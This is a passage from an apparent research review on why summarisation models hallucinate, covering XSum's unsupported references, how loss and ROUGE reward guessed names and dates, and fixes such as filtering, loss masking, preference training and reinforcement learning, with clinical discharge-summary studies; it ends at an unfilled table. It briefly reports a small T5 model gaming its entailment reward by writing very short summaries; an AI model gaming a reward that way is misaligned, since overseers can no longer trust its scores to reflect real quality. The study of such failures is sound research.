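| Transformer with pretraining | 38.4 | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |

More than three quarters of the references contained unsupported material, roughly the same share as for the models' summaries. This fits the idea that models imitate their references. But imitation can't explain every error, because only 7.4% of the references misrepresented something in the article, compared with 17% to 20% of the models' summaries.

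Two later checks also found that few XSum references were fully supported by their articles. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) had to edit about 90% of 500 XSum references to make them consistent with the articles, compared with about 30% for CNN/Daily Mail, a news collection whose summaries stay closer to the articles' wording. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) asked raters whether the article fully supported each of 100 XSum references, and only 23.6% of the answers were yes.

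Automatic checks are more lenient. The entailment model that Roit and colleagues used accepted 60% of XSum's training references. *mFACE* (2022) used a similar model to check XLSum, a news collection in 45 languages. The model accepted fewer than half of the references in all but three languages, with rates ranging from 28% for Punjabi to 69% for Japanese. Some of this variation may reflect how well the model handles each language, but the problem is clearly not confined to English.

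### Why training teaches a model to guess

One XSum article reports that a 28-year-old rugby player named Lam has re-signed for Bristol. The reference summary calls him "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" and says that he has a new two-year contract with "the Championship club until 2018". Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* that the first name, the division and the end date are missing from the article.

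The cross-entropy loss for the word "2018" is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If the article offers no clue to the year, the model can lower this loss only by learning which years usually follow "until" in reports of similar contracts. Suppose that the year is 2018 in 60% of such references, 2017 in 25% and 2019 in 15%. If $q(v)$ is the share of year $v$ and $p(v)$ is the model's probability for it, the average loss for this word is:

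$$L = -\sum_{v} q(v) \log p(v)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.94 (using natural logarithms) when $p(v) = q(v)$ for every year, that is, when the model has learned the usual frequencies. A model that gave each year a probability of only 1%, because the article mentions none, would have a loss of 4.6. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, stress that this kind of loss grows without bound as the probability of a reference word approaches zero. A model therefore can't reach a low loss by ignoring the unsupported references.

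When the trained model summarises a new article about a contract, it is likely to write "until 2018" and to be right in 60% of cases. Overlap metrics reward this guess. The reference about Lam has 16 words, counting "two-year" as one. A summary that copies it but stops after "club" has 14 words, all of which match, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 28/30, or 0.93. If the model adds "until 2018" and is right, the score rises to 1.00. If the year is wrong, 15 of the 16 words still match and the score is 0.94, slightly higher than without the date, because "until" matches. A check against the article would find one more unsupported fact whether the guess is right or wrong.

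The same reasoning gives a general rule. With $M$ matching words, $S$ words in the summary and $G$ in the reference, ROUGE-1 F1 is $2M/(S+G)$. Adding $k$ words, of which $m$ match, raises the score if:

$$\frac{2(M+m)}{S+k+G} > \frac{2M}{S+G} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{m}{k} > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Good models get ROUGE scores of about 0.45 on XSum. At that level, adding a guessed word raises the average score if such guesses are right more than 22.5% of the time. A model can therefore raise its score by adding names and dates that are usually wrong.

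Such guesses appear in real summaries. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a summary by PEGASUS that names Ivan Watson, whom the source document doesn't mention. Watson is a CNN correspondent whom other articles in the training set associate with Yemen, and the name probably came from those articles. In the summaries Maynez and colleagues studied, the model that correctly added "2016" to the London mayoral election also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

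### How removing unsupported words from training changes the scores

If this account is correct, unsupported references should be harder to learn than supported ones. Kang and Hashimoto tested this on Gigaword, a dataset whose references are news headlines. They classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% required facts missing from the text. One headline about a Microsoft software release added that the release was due on Thursday. The unsupported headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, so they accounted for 47% of the total loss.

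Unsupported words also take longer to learn. Goyal and colleagues saved two models, BART and PEGASUS, at ten stages of fine-tuning and had each version summarise 800 articles. Contrary to their expectation, errors on XSum became more common with training. After a tenth of the training, BART already reworded its sources about as much as the references do, and its ROUGE-1 was 41.9. By the end, its ROUGE-1 had risen to 44.7, but the share of sentences that an automatic checker judged unfaithful had gradually risen too.

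A more direct test varies the references while keeping the number of training examples fixed. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) splits XSum's training set into about 50,000 clean and 150,000 potentially noisy examples. As the share of noisy examples grew, the models' ROUGE scores rose, but the share of names and other entities judged factual fell. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the clean and noisy articles may differ in other ways.

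Leaving out the bad references has had mixed results. Roit and colleagues fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on only the 60% of references their entailment model accepted. ROUGE-L fell from 37.6 to 36.2, and the share of summaries the entailment model accepted rose from 64% to 75%. However, human raters found 31.3% of the summaries supported, compared with 27.3% without filtering, and the difference was within the margin of error. The filter was probably too weak. If the raters' figure of 23.6% for supported references holds for the whole collection, at most about 40% of the references that passed were fully supported.

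A stricter filter leaves fewer training examples. *mFACE* gives the example of Scottish Gaelic, where filtering would cut the training set from 1,313 examples to 557. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that a narrower filter, which removes references that name entities absent from the article, lowers ROUGE only slightly. Researchers have also tested cleaned references on hospital discharge summaries.

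Another approach keeps the reference but ignores its unsupported words. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained a checker on 2,000 summaries that people had annotated word by word. They then changed the training loss to:

$$L = -\sum_{t} M_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

where $M_t$ is 0 if the checker considers word $y_t$ unsupported and 1 otherwise. In the example about Lam, "2018" would no longer affect training if the checker caught it. On XSum, the share of sentences with an error fell from 74.0% to 61.4%. The same checker had selected the words and counted the errors, which favours the method, but human ratings also improved. Seven people judged summaries of 50 articles, and the share of judgments that a summary was factual rose from 37.4% to 46.5%.

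Kang and Hashimoto's own method, loss truncation, needs no checker. It trains normally at first and then drops the examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that most of them are unsupported. In Goyal and Durrett's test, it raised the human score only to 39.1%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that dropping whole summaries is too coarse, since perhaps only three or four of the roughly 20 words in an XSum summary are wrong. When they dropped individual high-loss words instead, errors became rarer and ROUGE stayed about the same. A model can therefore reach a similar ROUGE without learning all the unsupported words, and the late rise in BART's score must have come partly from other things the model learned.

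### Models that never trained on XSum

A model that is prompted without being trained on XSum cannot have learned patterns from its references. Tam and colleagues compared the probabilities that 23 language models assigned to a consistent and an inconsistent summary of the same article. The models usually assigned the consistent summary a higher probability, but T0 and FLAN-T5, whose training had included XSum, did so less often than the others. The inconsistent summaries came from systems trained for summarisation on XSum, so T0 and FLAN-T5 may also have assigned them higher probabilities because their style was familiar from training.

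Ye and colleagues report a much larger contrast in generated summaries. On XSum, fine-tuned BART, a 406-million-parameter model, has a ROUGE-L of 36.4 and an AlignScore of 61.9 out of 100. LLaMA-3.2-3B, which they prompted without training it on the task, has a ROUGE-L of 19.2 but an AlignScore of 86.1. Their results table obscures this difference in training by labelling both rows "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning).

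The same pattern holds for the other two models. Fine-tuned GPT-J scores 25.0 and 59.7, while a prompted 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 14.8 and 82.5. But the prompted models are also newer and had different training before release, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from XSum's references. Changing the training of a single model is more informative.

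### Preference training on similar summaries

Ye and colleagues trained each of the four models further without using any reference summaries. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes two similar summaries of the same article. Either both come from beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial summaries in parallel, or one comes from beam search and the other from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step.
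2. Two metrics compare each summary with the article. SBERTScore finds the most similar source sentence for each summary sentence, and SummaC estimates whether the source sentences entail the summary.
3. If the metrics disagree about which summary is better, the pair is dropped.
4. The remaining pairs train the model to make the better summary more probable relative to the worse one.

They generated 1,000 pairs per model and dataset. The agreement filter in step 3 removed between 27% and 37% of them.

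The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $y_w$ be the better summary, $y_l$ the worse one, $p_0$ the probabilities of the model before this training and $p_\theta$ its current ones. In its usual form, the loss for one pair is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

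The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.5, doubling the probability of the better summary and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to 0.41. If two summaries begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both terms and cancel. When the summaries are similar, more of the training signal therefore comes from the words that make one of them less consistent.

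Ye and colleagues tested the method on XSum and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. For 500 documents from each dataset, they also asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) to choose between the summaries from before and after training.

| Dataset | Model | AlignScore | ROUGE-L | ChatGPT preferred the new summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BART, fine-tuned | 61.9 → 86.6 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
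| | GPT-J, fine-tuned | 59.7 → 75.8 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 44.2% |
| | LLaMA, prompted | 86.1 → 88.7 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
| | DeepSeek, prompted | 82.5 → 83.2 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 39.0% |
| TL;DR | BART, fine-tuned | 84.9 → 94.2 | 25.8 → 22.4 | 47.2% |
| | GPT-J, fine-tuned | 89.6 → 93.8 | 26.8 → 22.3 | 46.8% |
| | LLaMA, prompted | 91.4 → 93.5 | 15.6 → 15.1 | 43.4% |
| | DeepSeek, prompted | 89.1 → 90.9 | 15.8 → 15.1 | 40.8% |

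AlignScore rose and ROUGE-L fell in all eight cases. On XSum, BART ended up matching the much larger prompted LLaMA on AlignScore and kept most of its advantage in ROUGE-L. BART's smaller size alone therefore does not explain why it was originally less consistent.

The agreement filter raised BART's AlignScore on XSum from 78.5 to 86.6 when the pairs came from beam search alone. But in five of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and pair type, AlignScore was slightly higher without the filter.

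No people judged these summaries. AlignScore and SummaC both rely on models of entailment, so some of the gain may come from errors that the two metrics share. There is some evidence that AlignScore agrees with readers. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) selected 100 pairs of Reddit summaries in which only one summary in each pair had an AlignScore above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. People preferred the higher-scoring summary in 69 of the pairs.

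### Preferring beam search without scoring the summaries

Choi and colleagues had earlier used preference training without any consistency metric, always treating the beam-search summary as better than a randomly sampled one. This raised BART's AlignScore on XSum from 61.9 to 66.4 and lowered its ROUGE-L from 36.4 to 35.8. With Mistral-7B, AlignScore rose from 66.3 to 68.6 and ROUGE-L from 30.7 to 31.1, so a gain in consistency doesn't always reduce overlap.

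The rule failed when the two summaries were similar. When Choi and colleagues trained GPT-J on TL;DR with greedy summaries as the worse ones, its ROUGE-L fell from 26.7 to 0.9. They suggest that the similarity confuses the model. Ye and colleagues trained BART on pairs of beam-search and greedy summaries from XSum. The fixed rule gave an AlignScore of 36.3, while labels from the two metrics gave 86.1. This suggests that the problem is instead wrong labels, since a beam-search summary is more consistent on average but not in every pair.

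In their main comparison, Ye and colleagues ran Choi and colleagues' method only on similar pairs, where it works badly, and reported an AlignScore of 62.0 for BART on XSum. In a fairer comparison, where both methods use beam-search and sampled summaries, the fixed rule scores 66.4 and the metric labels score 72.0.

The rule works because decoding, the procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities, has a large effect on consistency. With the same weights, BART's AlignScore on XSum is 61.9 with beam search, 58.9 with greedy decoding and 19.2 with random sampling. For LLaMA, the figures are 86.1, 83.6 and 67.3. Random sampling sometimes picks improbable words, which are less likely to fit either the article or the reference, so overlap with the reference falls too. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, Mistral-7B's ROUGE-L on XSum was 30.6 with beam search and 22.8 with sampling.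 Comparing an adapted model with a general one can therefore mislead if the two use different decoding.

Decoding can also improve consistency while lowering ROUGE. Choi and colleagues report that a decoding method designed to favour faithful continuations raised BART's AlignScore to 67.8 and lowered its ROUGE-L to 34.3. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) mostly avoided this drop in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk*. They generated 16 candidate summaries and selected one by its consistency with the article and its agreement with 64 other summaries from the same model. On XSum, a consistency metric not used in the selection rose from 16.9 to 27.8, and ROUGE rose slightly. But when the candidates came from a variant of beam search, the original summaries still had the highest ROUGE.

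### Fewer errors or less detail

ROUGE may fall after consistency training because the model no longer adds unsupported details that happen to match the references, or because it leaves out details that the article does support. Roit and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, because they measured summary length and asked people about more than consistency.

They started from the T5 model fine-tuned on XSum and used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes summaries and training makes those with high rewards more probable. For a summary $y$ of article $x$, the total reward was:

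$$r(x, y) = (1 - \alpha) \log \Pr(x \text{ entails } y) + \alpha \log \frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The first term comes from the entailment model. The second discourages summaries that are much less probable under the original model than under the new one, so a larger $\alpha$ keeps the new model closer to the original. Three raters then judged summaries of 100 articles. The last three columns give the percentage of positive answers, with a margin of error of about five points.

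| Summaries | ROUGE-L | Length in tokens | Supported | Covers what matters | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | – | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |
| Fine-tuned model | 37.6 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 37.3 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 34.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

With the larger $\alpha$, the share of supported summaries rose by almost 12 percentage points and ROUGE-L hardly fell. With the smaller $\alpha$, the share more than doubled, but the summaries became 18% shorter and ROUGE-L fell by almost three points.

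Shorter summaries appear to explain most of that fall in ROUGE-1, from 45.3 to 41.8. If the references average 23 words, the F1 formula implies about 10.1 matching words per summary before the training and 8.5 after it. The share of the summary's words that match the reference hardly changed, from 47% to 48%. The summaries lost about four words each, of which 1.6, or about 40%, would have matched. Removing words lowers the score when more than about 23% of them match. These figures are rough because they treat averages as if they described a single summary.

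The summaries had lost detail, but much of it may have been unsupported. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's verdict on a summary changed during training with the larger $\alpha$, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the summarisation model had dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one, writing that two astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than that they had landed in Florida. Because the sample included only cases where the verdict changed, it can't show how many supported details were also lost. Raters said more often than before that the summary covered what mattered, which suggests that few important details were lost.

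A much smaller T5 model, with 220 million parameters, did worse. It learned to score well on the entailment model by writing summaries half as long as the references. A model can also score well on consistency by copying the source. When Choi and colleagues repeated their training over several rounds, the summaries copied more and more of the source's wording, but Roit and colleagues found only a small increase in copied passages.

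If ROUGE fell mainly because the models made fewer guesses, consistency training should reduce overlap less on datasets with better-supported references. TL;DR seems to be one, since the entailment model accepted 94% of the fine-tuned T5 model's summaries there, compared with 64% on XSum. In the study by Roit and colleagues, ROUGE-L on TL;DR stayed at 29.1 while the acceptance rate rose to 99%, as expected. In the study by Ye and colleagues, however, the two fine-tuned models lost more ROUGE-L on TL;DR than on XSum. That study's training method probably also removed supported details or changed the style, but summary length isn't reported, so it's hard to say which.

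ChatGPT's choices also suggest that the summaries lost something useful in training. It preferred the summaries from before the training in seven of the eight comparisons, all but BART on XSum. But with 500 documents per comparison, results between about 46% and 54% could be due to chance. Of the four comparisons involving fine-tuned models, only GPT-J on XSum shows a clear preference for the earlier summaries.

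Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that supervised fine-tuning on human-written references makes summaries more fluent and informative, but this can't account for LLaMA and DeepSeek, which had no such training and whose summaries ChatGPT preferred most strongly. The second is that Ye and colleagues' own models leave out some details to reduce the risk of error, which they conclude because ChatGPT, when it gave reasons, mostly said that the summaries it preferred contained more detail. This explanation fits all the models better. The human raters in Roit and colleagues' study preferred the shorter summaries, but they answered separate questions about support, coverage and conciseness, whereas ChatGPT gave one overall verdict and was instructed to put faithfulness first only if both summaries were poor.

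## Hospital discharge summaries: the effect of what doctors wrote

Like XSum's references, doctors' summaries of hospital stays often contain details missing from the source document, in this case because the doctor knows more about the patient than the document records. Two studies of the same clinical task show how such references affect a model. In both, people with medical training counted the errors, so the results don't depend on an automatic factuality score.

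### From the hospital course to the patient's instructions

When a patient leaves hospital, the doctors write a discharge note. One section, the Brief Hospital Course, tells other clinicians what happened during the stay, mostly in medical terms and abbreviations. Another, the Discharge Instructions, explains the stay to the patient in everyday language and adds advice. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) made a summarisation task with the hospital course as the source document and the instructions as the reference summary. They used MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of 331,793 anonymised notes from a Boston hospital, and had 100,175 pairs left after removing templates, greetings and very short texts. The source documents average 552 words and the references 113.

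Hegselmann and colleagues used only the hospital course, to make checking by hand feasible and to fit the models' input limits. The hospital course is itself a summary, and all the sections that precede the instructions average 2,089 words, almost four times its length. The doctor who wrote the instructions had access to the whole record and had probably spoken to the patient, so the instructions may tell a patient to wear a sling for six weeks when the hospital course gives no duration.

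A longer source document doesn't close this gap. *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* (Ando, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) traced the content of 24 Japanese discharge summaries, which doctors had written for other doctors. About 39% of the content did not come from the notes made during the stay. Of that 39%, 43% came from the patient's earlier records, 18% from referral letters and 11% from no document, which suggests the doctor's memory or reasoning. The share from outside the notes ranged from 23% to 60% across five hospitals, so the average is only a rough guide.

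In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap in MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same hospital. They used the hospital course as the reference and all earlier notes from the stay as the source. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and other medical terms in the references had a match in those notes. One reference reports that a chest tube came out "without complications", while the notes mention only its removal.

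### How the annotators counted hallucinations

Hegselmann and colleagues had two sixth-year medical students mark the hallucinations in 100 of the doctors' summaries. The students treated the hospital course as the only evidence about the patient, but accepted general medical knowledge and routine advice, such as taking medications as prescribed. They marked only the words that had to change to correct a statement, and gave each error one of eleven labels. Nine labels cover unsupported facts, such as conditions, procedures, medications and times. The other two cover contradictions of the hospital course and contradictions of medical knowledge.

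After discussing their marks, the students agreed on 286 hallucinations, or 2.86 per summary. Of these, 271 were unsupported and only 15 contradicted the hospital course. The work took each student 36 hours. On average, both students had independently found only 1.55 of the 2.86 hallucinations per summary, so another pair of annotators could easily have reached a different total.

### Training on original and cleaned references

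Hegselmann and colleagues then removed or replaced every marked hallucination by hand. They used LoRA to fine-tune one copy of Llama 2 70B on the 100 original references and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They also prompted GPT-4 with five original examples, five cleaned examples or none. All five systems summarised the same 20 hospital courses, and the students marked the summaries without knowing which system had produced each one.

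| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| | None | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Cleaning the references reduced Llama's hallucinations by 40%. The summaries stayed about as long and left out about as many key facts, so the reduction did not come from writing less. This comparison isolates the effect of the references better than filtering XSum does, because both copies of Llama were trained on the same 100 patients and only the references differed.

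However, the sample is small, and the number of hallucinations varied widely between summaries, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 2.0. If the two sets of 20 summaries were independent, the difference of 1.05 would have a standard error of about 0.7, so it could be due to chance. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this because both models summarised the same source documents. For GPT-4, the difference is six hallucinations across 20 summaries, and five cleaned examples worked about as well as no examples.

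Adams and colleagues had tested the same idea on a much larger scale. Their automatic checks classified 59% of the reference sentences as unsupported, and a second model rewrote these sentences to fit the notes. They then trained a summarisation model on the revised references. The share of medical terms in its summaries that had no match in the notes fell from 36.8% to between 3.8% and 5.6%, depending on the style of rewriting. Removing poorly supported references lowered this share only to 18.4%. Ignoring individual unsupported terms during training, which had helped on XSum, lowered it only to 33.8%.

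The study used the same matching rule to help select sentences for rewriting and to measure the outcome, which favours the method. A clinician also rated the consistency of ten summaries from each of three models. The average score out of 5 was 1.5 for the model trained on the original references, 3.2 for the one trained on filtered references and 3.5 for the one trained on rewritten references. These ratings support the benefit of better references but suggest that rewriting has a smaller advantage over filtering than the matching rule indicated.

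### Overlap scores for the same task

Hegselmann and colleagues report automatic scores only for models trained on the original references or on none, so the effect of cleaning on ROUGE is unknown. The table shows the scores on 100 test documents from the part of the dataset that also supplied the annotated summaries. They retrained LED-large, an older and much smaller model, in full. SARI is a score for text simplification.

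| Model | Training or prompt examples | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED-large | 20,942 | 46.2 | 17.4 | 28.9 | 87.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 41.8 | 13.6 | 24.8 | 86.4 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 43.1 | 12.9 | 23.9 | 86.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4 | None | 41.8 | 11.4 | 22.3 | 86.4 | 42.3 |

LED-large has the highest score in every column. But when the two students rated summaries for consistency from 1 to 5, LED-large got a median of 3, meaning one major error or more than two minor ones. GPT-4 did clearly better. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics "do not correlate well with faithfulness and quality".

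They base this on the reversed ranking of a few models and give no correlation coefficient. The reversal is secure only for LED-large and GPT-4 without examples, because the other two systems were given new examples with cleaned and improved references for the ratings, so the students rated different versions from those in the table. LED-large and GPT-4 differ in far more than their exposure to the references. Still, LED-large, which had learned from the most references, resembled the doctors' own summaries in wording and had the same median consistency of 3, which points to imitation.

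### What fine-tuning added to an 8-billion-parameter model

Hegselmann and colleagues did not test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning on the original references made it less consistent. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) provide this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, using the same task and a similar annotation procedure. Two clinicians independently marked hallucinations without knowing which model had written each summary, then settled their disagreements. Clinicians also rated four aspects of quality from 1 to 5.

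| Model | Hallucinations | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on clinicians' references | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| Llama 8B, preference training | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 36 | 3.55 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.08 |

Fine-tuning almost doubled the number of hallucinations. Fluency and coherence ratings rose while consistency ratings fell, so the average of the four ratings hardly changed, from 3.79 to 3.75, and didn't reveal the drop in consistency.

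Seethakantha and colleagues don't state how many summaries the clinicians marked, but the test set they name contains 20 source documents. The ratings fit this number, since every average is a multiple of 0.025 before rounding, as it must be when two people each rate 20 summaries. If they marked 20, the model made 1.45 errors per summary before fine-tuning and 2.85 afterwards.

They also report no overlap scores, so their study establishes the loss of consistency but not a gain in ROUGE or BLEU. Hegselmann and colleagues measured overlap but not how fine-tuning changed it. Neither study therefore shows overlap rising while consistency falls in one model on this task.

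The types of error help to explain the loss. The next table combines both studies and shows the number of errors per 20 summaries. The count for the doctors' references covered 100 summaries, so the table gives one fifth of that total.

| Error | Doctors' references | Llama 2 70B, original references | Llama 2 70B, cleaned references | Llama 8B, prompted | Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 8B, preference training |
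|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 10.4 | 16 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Unsupported procedure | 3.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Unsupported medication | 6.8 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Unsupported time | 7.0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Unsupported location | 5.8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Other unsupported detail | 20.4 | 17 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Contradiction of the source | 3.0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
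| Total | 57.2 | 52 | 31 | 29 | 57 | 15 |

Fine-tuning the 8B model raised the number of unsupported statements from 21 to 50 but left contradictions almost unchanged. Cleaning the references for Llama 2 lowered unsupported statements from 49 to 27, again with little change in contradictions. One would expect both results if the models learn from the references to add plausible details, as they do on XSum. The references rarely contradict the source document, so a model has few examples of contradiction to learn from.

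Imitation doesn't explain every number. The fine-tuned 8B model invented procedures about three times as often as the doctors mentioned undocumented ones, and both fine-tuned models added fewer unsupported times than the doctors did. The match between the totals of 57 and 57.2 is also partly a coincidence, because different people marked the errors in the two studies. The second team probably marked more strictly, since GPT-4 without examples had 9 hallucinations in the first study and GPT-5 had 36 in the second, apparently on the same 20 hospital courses.

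In the second study, GPT-5 had more hallucinations than the prompted 8B model. Google's Gemma 3, with only 4 billion parameters, had 15, although a single clinician counted those. A larger or more capable model was therefore not automatically more consistent. GPT-5's higher relevance rating suggests its summaries covered more of the key facts, which also gave it more opportunities for error. Whether its error rate per statement was also higher can't be determined without the lengths of the summaries.

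### Preference training guided by an error detector

Seethakantha and colleagues reduced the count to 15 without using the doctors' references as training targets:

1. The prompted model writes a summary of a hospital course.
2. A detector marks statements that the hospital course may not support.
3. The model revises the summary, correcting or deleting marked statements that are wrong and keeping those that are right. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a fixed limit.
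4. Direct preference optimisation, the method that Ye and colleagues used for news, trains the model to prefer the revised summary to the first one.

Once trained, the model needs neither the detector nor the revisions. The best result came from pairs made with MedCAT, which links medical terms to standard vocabularies and so can flag terms that appear only in the summary. The paper gives preference-training results only for the better detector, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

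The 8B model reduced the number of hallucinations in its summaries only when it revised them with a detector. Without one, the number rose from 29 to 31. With MedCAT it fell to 25, and with a language model as the detector it fell to 22. MedCAT's benefit is surprising because Hegselmann and colleagues had found it to be a poor detector. In their test on model-written summaries, it found about 20% of the hallucinations, and only 3% of its warnings were correct. False warnings may do little harm here because the revising model can keep a marked statement if it is accurate.

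Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) warn in *VERI-DPO* that this sort of training can encourage clinical summarisers to leave things out. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90. The revision prompt also included an instruction to add important information missing from the first draft, so the preferred summaries were often more complete as well as more accurate.

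Contradictions were harder to remove. Revising the summaries with MedCAT had reduced them from 8 to 1, but the model trained on the revised summaries again produced 8, more than half of its remaining errors. A model can learn not to add new diagnoses or drugs in general, but to avoid contradictions it must read each record correctly. Contradictions are also the errors most likely to mislead a patient.

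### When an unsupported statement is an error

Hegselmann and colleagues say that the "hallucinations" in doctors' summaries usually aren't errors. A doctor may have agreed on a follow-up date just before discharge or changed a dose without updating the hospital course. The patient needs these details, but they make bad training examples because they teach a model to guess.

Hegselmann and colleagues wrote a fictional hospital course that recommends raising the patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, after discharge, but doesn't say by how much. The Llama model trained on original references told the patient to increase it to 1,000 mg twice a day. The researchers consider this reasonable advice of a kind patient summaries often contain. But the patient can't tell whether a doctor chose the dose or, as here, the model made it up.

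Some statements labelled unsupported can be inferred from the record by medical reasoning. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) tested this on model-written notes of 100 consultations. A language model that accepted only what the conversation explicitly stated flagged 35% of the claims as hallucinations. When it had access to medical vocabularies and instructions to accept reasonable medical inferences, it flagged 9%, close to the human annotators' 10%. This problem affects the hospital summaries less, because the students had already accepted general medical knowledge.

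For a doctor checking a draft, it helps to know whether the record contradicts a statement or just doesn't mention it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares each statement with the patient's record and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". A statement that the record doesn't address may be a hallucination or new information from the clinician, and the doctor who treated the patient is well placed to decide which. The labels are hard to tell apart, though. When at least one of three clinicians chose "not supported", they agreed with each other only about a third of the time.

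Giving the model more of the record would provide support for some of these statements. In the Japanese summaries, earlier records and referral letters would supply about 62% of the missing content. About 15% of a typical summary would still have to come from elsewhere, including the doctor's memory, so Ando and colleagues recommend that a model write the draft and a doctor complete it. However, Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact, an automatic checker, to be less accurate when doctors edit a model's draft. Its labels for short factual statements matched the clinicians' verdicts in up to 89% of cases for model-written summaries, but less often for summaries written by doctors.

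## US Supreme Court opinions: automatic scores against legal experts

When the US Supreme Court decides a case, it publishes an opinion giving its decision and reasons, along with an official summary called a syllabus. A lawyer on the Court's staff writes the syllabus from the opinion, and the Justices approve it. The reference summaries in XSum and the hospital studies often contained details missing from the source, but a syllabus should contain very few such details. If a model trained on syllabuses still misstates opinions, the main reason is unlikely to be that it learned to imitate unsupported details.

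*CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) pairs 25,600 opinions from 1815 to 2019 with their syllabuses. A small model fine-tuned on syllabuses beat GPT-4 on most automatic scores, but law students preferred GPT-4's summaries and found more errors in the fine-tuned model's.

### The models and their training

Modern syllabuses begin with the facts of the case, followed by the word "Held:" and the Court's conclusions and reasoning. Heddaya and colleagues selected the 6,683 cases with this structure and used 5,455 for training, 606 for validation and 622 for testing. Opinions in the test set average 6,640 words and syllabuses average 750.

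The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. During training, the model received a short instruction, the opinion and the syllabus, but only the words of the syllabus counted towards the loss. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the original Mistral model and GPT-4 Turbo to write summaries, without fine-tuning either one.

An optimisation program also fitted GPT-4's prompt to the references, choosing it by ROUGE-2 score on ten training cases. The chosen prompt asked for a concise summary in language suitable for an educated general audience, which is a poor description of a syllabus. Heddaya and colleagues also scored human-written summaries from two sources, the free website Oyez and the commercial service Westlaw.

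### Why the fine-tuned model scored higher

| Summaries | Words | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
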